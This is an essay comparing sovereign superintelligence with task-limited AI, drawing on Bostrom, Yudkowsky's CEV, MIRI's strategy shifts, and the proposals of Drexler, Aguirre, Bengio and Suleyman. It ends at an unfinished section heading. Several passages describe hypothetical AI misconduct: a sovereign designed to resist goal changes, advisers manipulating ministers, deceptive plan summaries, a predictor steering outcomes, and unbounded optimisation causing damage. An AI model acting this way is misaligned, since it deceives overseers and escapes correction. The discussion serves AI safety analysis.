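# Whether a world that never launches an autonomous superintelligence is an acceptable final outcome

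## What a world without a sovereign superintelligence is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual work. A sovereign is a superintelligence that pursues broad, long-term goals in the world on its own authority. Some writers on AI see a sovereign with the right goals as the proper endpoint of AI development. Others hold that humanity could use only task-limited AI forever and lose little that matters. Task-limited AI, however capable, does bounded tasks that people set and then stops. Still others would postpone launching a sovereign indefinitely and leave the choice to later generations.

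Whether a world that never launches a sovereign superintelligence is an acceptable final outcome depends on what else that world contains. It might be full of superhuman machines that cure diseases on request, or it might be a world where AI research stopped.

### Four types of system

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible systems into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic, though Bostrom mostly reserves the word for systems that can answer questions on any subject. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

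The fourth type, the tool, is harder to define. Bostrom describes it as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", and readers argue over that definition in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the guide. One says that the difference between a tool and an agent mostly vanishes once somebody presses the start button. Another takes a tool to be something that always waits and does nothing by default. Bostrom doubts that highly capable tools would stay distinct from agents, because a program that searches very powerfully for solutions may begin to plan its own search and would then behave much like an agent.

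The types differ little in what they could ultimately achieve. An oracle could write step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, and anyone could turn a genie into an oracle by ordering it only to answer questions. Bostrom imagines a sovereign whose goal is to obey the commands people would have given a genie, and asks what important difference would remain. He thinks the types matter mainly as approaches to control, since people can seal off an oracle from the world but not a sovereign. *Superintelligence 15* suggests arranging the types by how far a system pursues goals and by how much ongoing say humans have in what it does. This second measure, oversight, separates a sovereign from task-limited AI.

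### Where a task ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, calls a genie a "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which he contributed, defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with bounded effort and resources. Oracles are a subtype. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that users identify short-term goals for a task-directed AGI, while a sovereign does its own long-term strategic planning.

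Giving an AI a bounded goal does not ensure that its effort will be bounded. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice". Suppose the broomstick must fill a cauldron by one o'clock, and scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full and 0 otherwise. Although there is one cauldron, one deadline and a top score that a few buckets will reach, a broomstick that maximises its expected score never decides it has finished. Its cameras or memory might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the chance of success at 0.999, another bucket might raise that to 0.9991, so it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

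The remedy is a rule under which the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. It would then not keep ranking ever more laborious plans higher. The rule still permits waste and damage, because flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, and the broomstick could still wreck the world after one o'clock. Every subprocess inside the machine would need the same kind of limit. Engineers have to build these limits in, because a modest order alone does not make a machine task-limited.

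A commenter on the same entry notes that people tend to picture a "task AI" as a machine without autonomy, whereas the definition allows one that works unsupervised. The definition limits the machine's mandate, so a genie might run a laboratory for a year without consulting anyone and still be task-limited, provided that people set the job and the genie stops when it is finished.

### One disease, three machines

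Suppose a health ministry wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease and has an oracle. Officials choose the question, and the oracle replies with a drug design and a way to test it. Researchers check the reasoning as far as they can and run trials, and a regulator approves or rejects the treatment. People then decide what to ask next, if anything. They make the decisions at every stage, but their approval is only as good as their understanding of the answer. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that ranks its plans by whether people would agree with its summary of them. The top plan might be to kill all humans, summarized as "cure all humans".

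With a genie, the ministry gives an order to develop a cure in specified laboratories, on a set budget, by a set date, and without harming anyone. The genie plans the work and carries it out. Depending on the design, someone may have to approve the plan first. Bostrom describes a genie that previews a command's likely results and waits for confirmation, and Arbital lists the chance to query users before and during a task as one of the advantages of genies. Once the cure exists, the genie stops and the ministry decides what to do next.

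A sovereign superintelligence pursues a goal its builders set before launch rather than taking requests. In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), that goal is what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer, where those wishes agree. After launch, the sovereign decides whether to work on Alzheimer's disease before malaria or war, chooses the method, weighs the side effects and moves on to whatever it ranks next. It may consult people, and a benevolent one presumably would, but it decides when to consult them and how much weight to give their answers.

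Some cases in between are hard to classify. In the discussion under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, one participant proposes a machine that asks its user for instructions only occasionally and otherwise acts on its best guess at what the user would have said. He argues that a genie that needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become unworkable. But on most days no person chooses what this machine does. The less often it asks, the closer it comes to being a sovereign, even if every guess is right.

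### Three worlds that never launch a sovereign

"Never launching" can describe at least three different worlds. In the first, which might be called the set-task world, people have superintelligent capability but use it only for set tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), describes a version in which a wide range of AI services reaches superintelligent ability with no single agent in charge.

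In the Tool AI world, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), no system is at once highly autonomous, highly general and superhuman. Aguirre's Tool AI may pursue goals, as long as it lacks at least one of these properties and people can control it to a degree that matches its power. Bostrom's tool, by contrast, is designed to have no goal-directed behaviour.

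In the frozen world, AI stays near the level it had reached when governments halted its development. The closest thing to a plan for this comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

| | Superhuman system in one narrow field | Superhuman general system under close human direction | Superhuman general system working alone on a set task | Sovereign |
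|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-task world | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool AI world | Yes | Yes, if people can control it | No | No |
| Frozen world | Only if it predates the halt | No | No | No |

The year-long laboratory genie marks the boundary between the set-task world and the Tool AI world. Both are worlds of task-limited AI, and the rest of this report evaluates these two.

Arguments against the frozen world often don't apply to the set-task and Tool AI worlds. Bostrom's 2026 paper, for example, compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, and counts continuing deaths from disease and old age against never launching. That objection is fair against a frozen world. In the set-task world, however, superintelligent systems would also be working on disease and old age, so the lack of a sovereign would explain those deaths only if oracles and genies did the medical work much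 worse or more slowly than a sovereign would. The Tool AI world falls somewhere between, and how strongly the objection applies to it depends on how far medicine can advance without a system that is autonomous, general and superhuman all at once.

### Renunciation, deferral and finality

Renunciation is a decision never to launch a sovereign. Open-ended deferral is a decision not to launch one now, with no end date, which later generations may revisit. A world that has renounced could have the same machines and the same bans as one that has deferred, but only in the first would a later generation have to go back on the decision to launch a sovereign.

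Several proposals that seem to renounce superintelligence only defer it. Aguirre wants humanity to block its development, but says we "may eventually choose" to develop "more sovereign systems" once we have the science and institutions to do it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* holds that the first AGI should not be a sovereign, but gives the temptations of commanding a powerful AI as a reason to eventually want a sovereign directed by something like CEV.

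In practice, the distinction between deferring a launch and renouncing it can disappear. If every generation defers, nobody ever launches, and the outcome is the same as under renunciation, though nobody chose it. A renunciation can also fail to last, since the next parliament, or people in the next century, may repeal it.

An outcome is final if it will never be reversed, whether because nobody can reverse it or because nobody will. A treaty cannot guarantee that, but AI perhaps could. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes systems that could hold a goal such as a ban on certain weapons. Digital error correction and copies in many places would make errors in that goal extremely unlikely, even over millions or billions of years. In principle, a ban on sovereigns could last in the same way. But a superintelligence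 that enforced the ban for ever, on its own authority and against the wishes of later generations, would itself fit the definition of a sovereign.

People may be unable to undo the launch of a sovereign, because its designers might well have built it to resist any change to its goals. Aguirre calls the decision irreversible for this kind of reason. If people hold off, they can usually still launch one later.

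### What "acceptable" can mean

Someone who calls a world acceptable may mean that people live well in it, whatever the alternatives. Or they may mean that it is the best available, given the dangers of the alternatives. These standards often lead to different conclusions, because a miserable world can be the best available and a very pleasant one can be worse than what was achievable. The standard that sounds weakest is that the world not be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction or permanent confinement to a poor future. How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as humanity's potential. A person who measures potential by what humanity might do with whole galaxies could class a healthy, peaceful and permanently Earth-bound civilisation as a catastrophe, while someone with smaller ambitions would call it a triumph.

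Much therefore depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts throughout his 2026 paper, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. This view gives great weight to each person's own risk of dying.

The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. Existential risk then becomes the central concern, because extinction would prevent every life that might have come after it. Bostrom leaves the analysis from this perspective to later work.

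The kind of danger a world faces also matters, because background risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A small yearly risk therefore matters much more in a final outcome than in a temporary one. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.2 per cent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 per cent over a century and about 86 per cent over a thousand years.

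Launch risk is the one-off chance that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Bostrom compares the choice of whether to launch to that of a heart patient who can live with a small, accumulating daily risk or accept a much larger risk from surgery for the sake of many healthy years afterwards.

The frozen world avoids launch risk for as long as the freeze holds, and so does the Tool AI world if its limits hold. The set-task world still carries launch risk, because a superintelligent genie can go catastrophically wrong on its first order. That risk may be smaller than a sovereign's, but Arbital's guess is only that settling for a genie might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

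## The case for a sovereign as the goal

With a genie, people still have to do the long-range thinking. Yudkowsky notes in the comments under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI that this goes well if they correctly link the short-term goals they set to long-term outcomes. Those who want a sovereign doubt that people can keep doing this well enough forever, even with excellent machines to help them.

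Part of the doubt is that the danger keeps coming back. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues that as computers grow more powerful, building something that wipes out humanity takes less and less brilliance. Completing one task doesn't change this, because someone else can try to build such a thing the following year. A sovereign would still be operating then and could prevent the attempt. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity needed "emergency first aid", and that the best solution he could imagine was a superintelligence that gave it "a breathing space to grow up".

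Human decision-making may also be too slow. The participant in the Arbital discussion who thinks genies would soon become unworkable argues that people will need advice from AI systems to make their larger decisions, that those systems will in turn need decisions from humans, and that the effort could grow exponentially. He was defending a machine that guesses its users' instructions, but a sovereign would remove the bottleneck altogether.

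Another argument for a sovereign is that no one gives it orders after launch. Whoever commands a superintelligent genie holds enormous power for as long as they use it, which Arbital calls an "ongoing moral hazard". A sovereign's builders face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power. Yudkowsky also thought this arrangement was fair, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

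This case depends on the sovereign's goal. Some people would object to benevolent rule even if the goal were right, and if it is wrong, a sovereign that nobody can remove makes the mistake permanent. Defenders therefore need a goal that doesn't require its programmers to be wise, and the best-known attempt is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

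Yudkowsky argues against the obvious alternative, which is to program in some good principles. He imagines human values as a sum of components, U1 + U2 + ... + U245, which stand for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who choose ten principles supply, at best, rough copies of the first ten components. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy is inaccurate, and it will ignore U11 to U245. It might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty, because nobody put liberty on the list. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper that shares Yudkowsky's title, describes the remedy as a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection.

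Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. CEV applies the same idea to everybody, and to much harder questions.

Yudkowsky proposes that the superintelligence start from the wishes of everyone now alive. To justify this, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, work out what it would think after more learning and reflection, and include the whole world in that process.

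He starts from humanity as a whole rather than granting each person a separate wish, because a collective can later decide to hand its decisions over to individuals. Separate individuals could not redesign the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. The collective could also decide later whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees.

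Next, the AI models people's minds and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. It concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people change one another's minds, and he doesn't want to predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell.

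Ideally, the prediction would match what you would say if you had the missing knowledge, a year to think and another fifty years to grow up. Yudkowsky accepts that no machine could predict this perfectly. But it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposal, and he thinks that might be enough.

The AI also has to judge how much to trust each prediction. It measures spread, which is how unpredictable a person's wishes are, and muddle, which is how much those wishes contradict each other. Someone who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't is muddled about bananas. A third measure, distance, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

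People's extrapolated wishes will still conflict, so the AI looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among clear and predictable wishes without strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Stopping something also takes less agreement than starting it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. The AI waits where humanity's course is still open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

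Yudkowsky partly withdrew these weighing rules in the same essay. He had come to worry that a requirement to compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He kept the rules mainly as features of a pleasant world to live in, and left open whether they belonged in the starting procedure.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is only a starting procedure. The AI's main job is to work out what code humanity would want to run, and to run that instead. The result might be another superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution, or the AI might shut down. On the SL4 mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky added that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being an external thing that a separate AI tries to satisfy.

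If people chose to live under CEV for a while, Yudkowsky thought it should set a few background rules, like laws of nature, and leave the details of individual lives alone. He dislikes one existing rule of this kind, which is that people grow old, weaken and die. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, and direct voting could take over.

The programmers can stop the process before the final launch, but they may not steer it, because choosing the outcome themselves would amount to taking over the world. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. If the judge rejects it, Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts in all. After the final approval, the programmers have no special role.

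If humanity would reject sovereigns on reflection, a working sovereign based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should discover this and step down. Its defenders can therefore say that it leaves renunciation open. But somebody has to launch a superintelligence to find out what humanity would decide, so humanity bears the launch risk even if it would reject sovereigns. The decision might also not stay fully open to revision. Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaced CEV would include a bill of rights, which might bind every later system forever.

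### From building a sovereign to seeking a halt

Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe and benevolent, or "Friendly".

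The institute also intended to build a Friendly AI itself. In a video that first appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us", according to a commenter's transcription under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). How far the institute planned to act alone is still disputed. Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, originally described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after a participant called Habryka objected. By 2013, the institute planned to build such an AI itself only if necessary, according to its mission statement.

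Over the next few years, the plan shifted from a sovereign to a genie. Dai dates the change to 2014 or 2015, and another participant to around 2016. MIRI (2017) published the new strategy as part of a fundraising appeal. It reasons backwards from a good long-run future:

1. To choose such a future well, people need a stable period in which to improve their knowledge and judgement.
2. A stable period requires an end to the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe within decades.
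3. Ending that period requires some powerful new technology.
4. The likeliest way to get the technology in time is to have task-directed AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
5. The AGI should have the fewest capabilities that will do the job, since each extra capability makes it harder to align, that is, to give it the goals its makers intend.

The remaining steps concern the project itself, which would need trustworthy leadership, tight security and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand what every part of the system was doing. MIRI did not think any existing project met all these conditions. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had also concluded that AGI was probably closer than they had thought.

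The plan called for a "pivotal act", the term MIRI's circle used for an intervention large enough to change humanity's prospects. One suggestion was to copy human minds into computers and run them at speeds closer to an AI's. Another was to melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. When one participant in the later discussion proposed using AI to earn billions of dollars, someone at MIRI replied that the act had to be "much bigger than that".

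This plan didn't last either. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the institute made its first priority an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In the discussion of Dai's post, Habryka counts such a ban as itself a pivotal act.

MIRI had given up on building a sovereign as a first step, but had not clearly abandoned it as a goal. Its 2017 strategy lists "solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" as something people might do in the stable period. The participant who dates the change to 2016 remembers a plan to stabilize the world with a minimal AI. A team, probably of uploaded people, would then solve Friendliness in full and start a rapid rise to superintelligence. Even the halt was meant to last only until human understanding had drastically improved, and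 MIRI's leaders said at the time that they would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Still, the proposed role of a sovereign had changed by 2017. In the 2004 proposal, CEV would provide the breathing space and do much of the reflecting on humanity's behalf. The 2017 plan relied on a genie for the breathing space and left the reflecting to people, who would do it before anyone settled the long-run future. MIRI warned that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. If a genie or a treaty can secure the breathing space, defenders of a sovereign have to give another reason for building one.

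Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fits this pattern if Bostrom is right that they favour an eventual superintelligence. They argue against building it with the methods and people we have now. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from the book's online supplement, argues that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race, because nobody knows how to make an AI do what its operators intend. Solving that problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, and there is no room for error here.

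None of that implies that the problem is insoluble. Yudkowsky and Soares have both said that humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, for instance by uploading minds, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. There would be little reason to do so if the plan were never to build a superintelligence, so Bostrom's reading looks right. But a superintelligence need not be a sovereign, and wanting to build one eventually does not commit Yudkowsky and Soares to wanting a sovereign.

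### Problems a team cannot see

Dai thinks MIRI's old plan to build a sovereign was bad even given what people knew at the time. His main objection is that a small team may miss "illegible" safety problems, either because it doesn't find them or because it doesn't recognise them as problems. Even if alignment had turned out to be easy, with no such problems, the team could not have become confident enough of this to justify launching. A cautious team would therefore never have launched, which would have made the project pointless, and a team that did launch would have been reckless.

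Dai compares the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs that anyone could check and rivals had every incentive to attack. Some of the systems still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof had relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. A small group working quickly and in secret on a harder, less familiar problem would have less chance of catching such a mistake. It would also rely on its own controversial answers to philosophical questions. Dai recalls asking Yudkowsky how his teammates would catch his mistakes if he were the only philosopher among them.

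His other complaints are political. The plan would have given a small group world-altering power, most of the world would not have agreed to it, and it predictably encouraged others to join the race.

Steven Byrnes replied that he had understood the pitch to be that the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. If so, a list of its faults proves nothing without a comparison. Dai's preferred alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses to work on the problem. A longer reply, which its writer calls 75 per cent honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy, argues that today's geniuses have probably done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and that more of them would speed up both. It also argues that any project that builds superintelligence will face the same hidden problems, philosophical gambles and concentration of power. The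 writer thinks somebody will eventually build it, and that a large international project would probably do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010.

This defence works only if a halt can't be sustained. Otherwise, the faults that every project shares are a reason to have no project.

Another participant says that a team can try to solve the problem and not build the AI if it fails. In an older comment quoted in the thread, the researcher Carl Shulman said that a main reason for having a small team was that it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thinks MIRI did roughly this when its research disappointed. But MIRI stopped because it could see that it had no solution. Dai is worried about a team that wrongly believes it has one, and MIRI's retreat is weak evidence of how such a team would behave. Dai thinks everyone was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short,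 because he says MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had almost worked.

His objection applies to building a sovereign in haste and in secret. He says he would be more comfortable, though still worried about unknown problems, if thousands of leading researchers had examined a design over years or decades under rules that limited their biases. This is an argument for a long deferral, not for renunciation. However, the comparison with cryptography suggests that even decades of open review can miss something, and users can replace a broken code, which may not be possible with a sovereign.

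### Sovereigns as a test case

Yudkowsky also sees a reason to study sovereigns even if no one builds one. He believes people notice many important alignment problems only when they think about a machine that acts alone over the long term. Someone who starts with a genie may assume its limits solve a problem and dismiss it too early. He therefore recommends listing every problem a sovereign would raise, then checking which ones a particular genie design makes easier.

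Engineers who want a genie to cure a disease could easily leave the question of what people value to others, because the order is so narrow. If they had started with a sovereign, they would have had to ask what a good outcome is, how to describe it to a machine, and whether the machine would keep that goal as it rewrote itself. They could then ask which of these questions also arise when the genie has to avoid harmful side effects.

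This is good advice about the order in which to think, and it applies equally to people who never intend to launch a sovereign. In the comments under Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky puts the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie at more than 50 per cent. He also allows that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going on to a sovereign would add only about 1 per cent to the difficulty. Stopping at genies would then avoid very little of the technical problem, but people would still need a separate reason to go further.

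### Who still wants a sovereign

In 2025 and 2026, most arguments for eventually building superintelligence were not arguments for a sovereign in particular. Soares holds that superintelligence is necessary, though far from sufficient, for an amazing future, but superintelligent genies might supply much of what he wants. They might also supply much of the medical benefit that Bostrom's 2026 paper gives as a reason to build superintelligence.

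The need for lasting protection is a more direct argument for a sovereign. Some alignment researchers who support a ban on superintelligence for now still argue that even the best politics can only delay it, and that the final answer has to be technical. The long reply to Dai also treats any delay as temporary. Both positions assume that human restraint will not last, though neither names a sovereign as the only possible answer.

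Dai, who wants a pause, may supply the best example for those who favor a sovereign. He doubts that any single task given to a genie could end the danger. If an AI burned all the world's GPUs, he says, everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would begin again. Something would have to keep watch afterward. A sovereign could do that, but in principle inspectors under a treaty could too, or a genie that people used again whenever somebody built a new chip factory.

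## The case for task-limited AI as enough

If people could repeatedly use a genie to watch for new chip factories, they might get the other benefits of a sovereign the same way, one task at a time. Four proposals since 2019 come close to this view. In all four, people assign the tasks, but the proposals differ on how capable and independent any one system may become, and only one clearly rules out a sovereign forever.

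### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler starts by observing that AI developers already automate tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. He expects this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together can do any intellectual work, including building new services on request. AI would still improve AI, perhaps very fast, but the improvement would happen across a research industry, and no single program would have to rewrite itself.

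Drexler argues that an AI system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. A machine translation system, for example, does better if it knows a great deal about the world, but it still only translates. Drexler accepts services that are agents in the ordinary sense, such as the software that drives a car. He objects to putting general ability inside one system that pursues broad goals of its own, and he argues that nobody would gain by it.

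Part of Drexler's argument is true by definition. If comprehensive AI services cover everything a general agent could do, the agent adds nothing. But he still has to show that people can combine the services into large and difficult projects without a general agent coordinating them.

His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers by copying the way institutions organise big projects now. Spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands the whole undertaking. Suppose a government wants to replace all its coal-fired power stations. The work might divide like this:

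1. **Proposing.** Several AI systems draft rival plans, which they have no power to carry out.
2. **Checking.** Other systems look for faults in the plans and estimate their costs and risks. Some predict which parts people would object to, so that officials can spend their limited attention there.
3. **Choosing.** Ministers and legislators pick a plan, amend it or send it back.
4. **Executing.** The plan becomes many separate jobs, such as designing a battery or scheduling the construction of a power line. Each goes to a specialised system with a fixed scope and budget.
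5. **Reviewing.** Further systems compare the results with the plan, and people revise the plan or the aim.

People therefore set the aim, choose a plan and revise it, though machines may be superhuman at every stage.

The proposing systems would be dangerous if they learned to manipulate the ministers. Drexler thinks whether they learn to depends on how developers score them. If a system scores well whenever events turn out well, it can raise its score by steering ministers towards the plan it rates highest. Developers could instead score each plan on the results it would bring if adopted, so that persuading ministers would not raise the system's score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than sound.

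He also answers the worry that human decisions would become a bottleneck. Machines will take over in missile defence or high-frequency trading, where speed decides the outcome, but in strategy the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. The United States has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that provides for very fast counterstrikes. An AI able to make excellent decisions could offer a leader excellent options rather than decide itself, and a leader in a hurry could make "a quick, gut choice" among them. People could also approve a plan in advance that leaves machines room to respond to emergencies.

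This mostly answers the worry about the number of decisions, since people would need to make only the large ones. It does less to improve the quality of those decisions, because a minister who picks by instinct from plans she cannot evaluate is relying on whoever drew up the list.

### Closing the gates

Aguirre is less willing to let capability grow. The "gates" in his essay are the thresholds of AGI and superintelligence, and he wants governments to keep both closed. Systems beyond these thresholds have high autonomy, high generality and high capability, a combination that Tool AI rules out. A system with only one of these properties is usually easy to manage. An auction-bidding program acts alone but does one thing, and a small language model covers many subjects but none very well. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and need much more care.

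He would mainly control computing power, because training and running the largest models takes enormous amounts of it and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Governments would require developers to account for their computation and would cap it, both for training, which limits how capable a system becomes, and for operation, which limits how fast it works. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would face strict liability for any harm, while those who built more limited systems would get legal protection from that liability.

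"Engineering the future", the chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of autonomous superintelligence, says that control would require people to be closely involved in what a system does and to keep the key decisions for themselves. If a system acts alone, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such things today only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he calls the wider project very ambitious.

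Aguirre makes one large exception to the gates by letting people join limited components into a composite that is both highly general and highly capable as a whole. He cites Drexler's services as a model, so the two proposals are closer than the word "gates" suggests. The exception also relies heavily on whatever keeps the composite under control, because a composite with generality and superhuman ability lacks only autonomy.

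### A scientist with no stake in the answer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI with no agency at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data. The other weighs those theories to answer questions and gives its answers as probabilities.

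A task-limited AI could take part in research without running it or aiming for a particular result. It forms rival theories from existing observations, then suggests experiments, favouring those with the highest expected information gain, meaning those expected to most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results are added to the data.

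Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI could become agentic unintentionally. An AI that tried to maximise its long-run accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. An election forecast can influence the election, so several different forecasts might each come true if published, and the system would in effect choose among them. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training the system on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the outside world. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, and the system would keep no memory between questions.

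The training method would also penalise hidden goals, because it favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so ten bits of concealed instructions would cut it by a factor of 1,024. An elaborate plan would need far more than ten bits.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a consistent reasoner would reach from given starting beliefs and evidence. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human statements instead of imitating the people who made them. Training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers.

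A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent would roughly double the odds, and the system would withhold it if that increase exceeded its operators' limit.

A predictor could cause a disaster despite this guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those training might produce, and that training does not select for them. They prove that the chance of getting one is small under these and other assumptions.

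The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. There is not yet a finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, only a list of requirements. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents that contain the predictor. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

It is also not clear that a Scientist AI is meant to be the last step. Besides helping scientists and checking the actions of other AI systems, it is supposed to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, has the least agent-like proposal of the four, but its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes "agentic extensions" as a direction of its current research.

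### Superhuman in one field at a time

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, describes systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one field, with real limits on their autonomy. He expects them to deliver "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. He goes further in a Project Syndicate essay from the same year, which a New Zealand news site ran as *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*. He writes that superintelligence "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

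That is explicit renunciation. Aguirre leaves the choice to a later and better-prepared humanity, and Drexler thinks general agents could arrive in a world that already has superintelligent security services to contain them. Both mainly argue that task-limited AI is enough for now, or enough to make agents unnecessary. The claim that it should be enough forever needs more support than either gives it, and Suleyman adds little. He observes that nobody he has met can explain how to keep a constantly self-improving system safe. That is a reason for limits today, but it isn't evidence of what people may know in two centuries.

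A medical system fits Suleyman's description well, but the AI companion he promises everyone fits it less easily. The companion is meant to help its owner learn, get things done and carry the mental load of daily life, so it would need to know about most of what people do, and its job would never finish. Suleyman also rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up with its competitors in that race.

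The four proposals would treat a genie that runs a laboratory alone for a year very differently. Drexler would split its work among many services, with people approving the plan and the budget. Aguirre would forbid it if it were both general and superhuman. A Scientist AI could choose the experiments, but somebody else would have to run them. Suleyman might allow the genie if it stuck to medicine and had tight enough limits.

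### Do tools give people almost everything?

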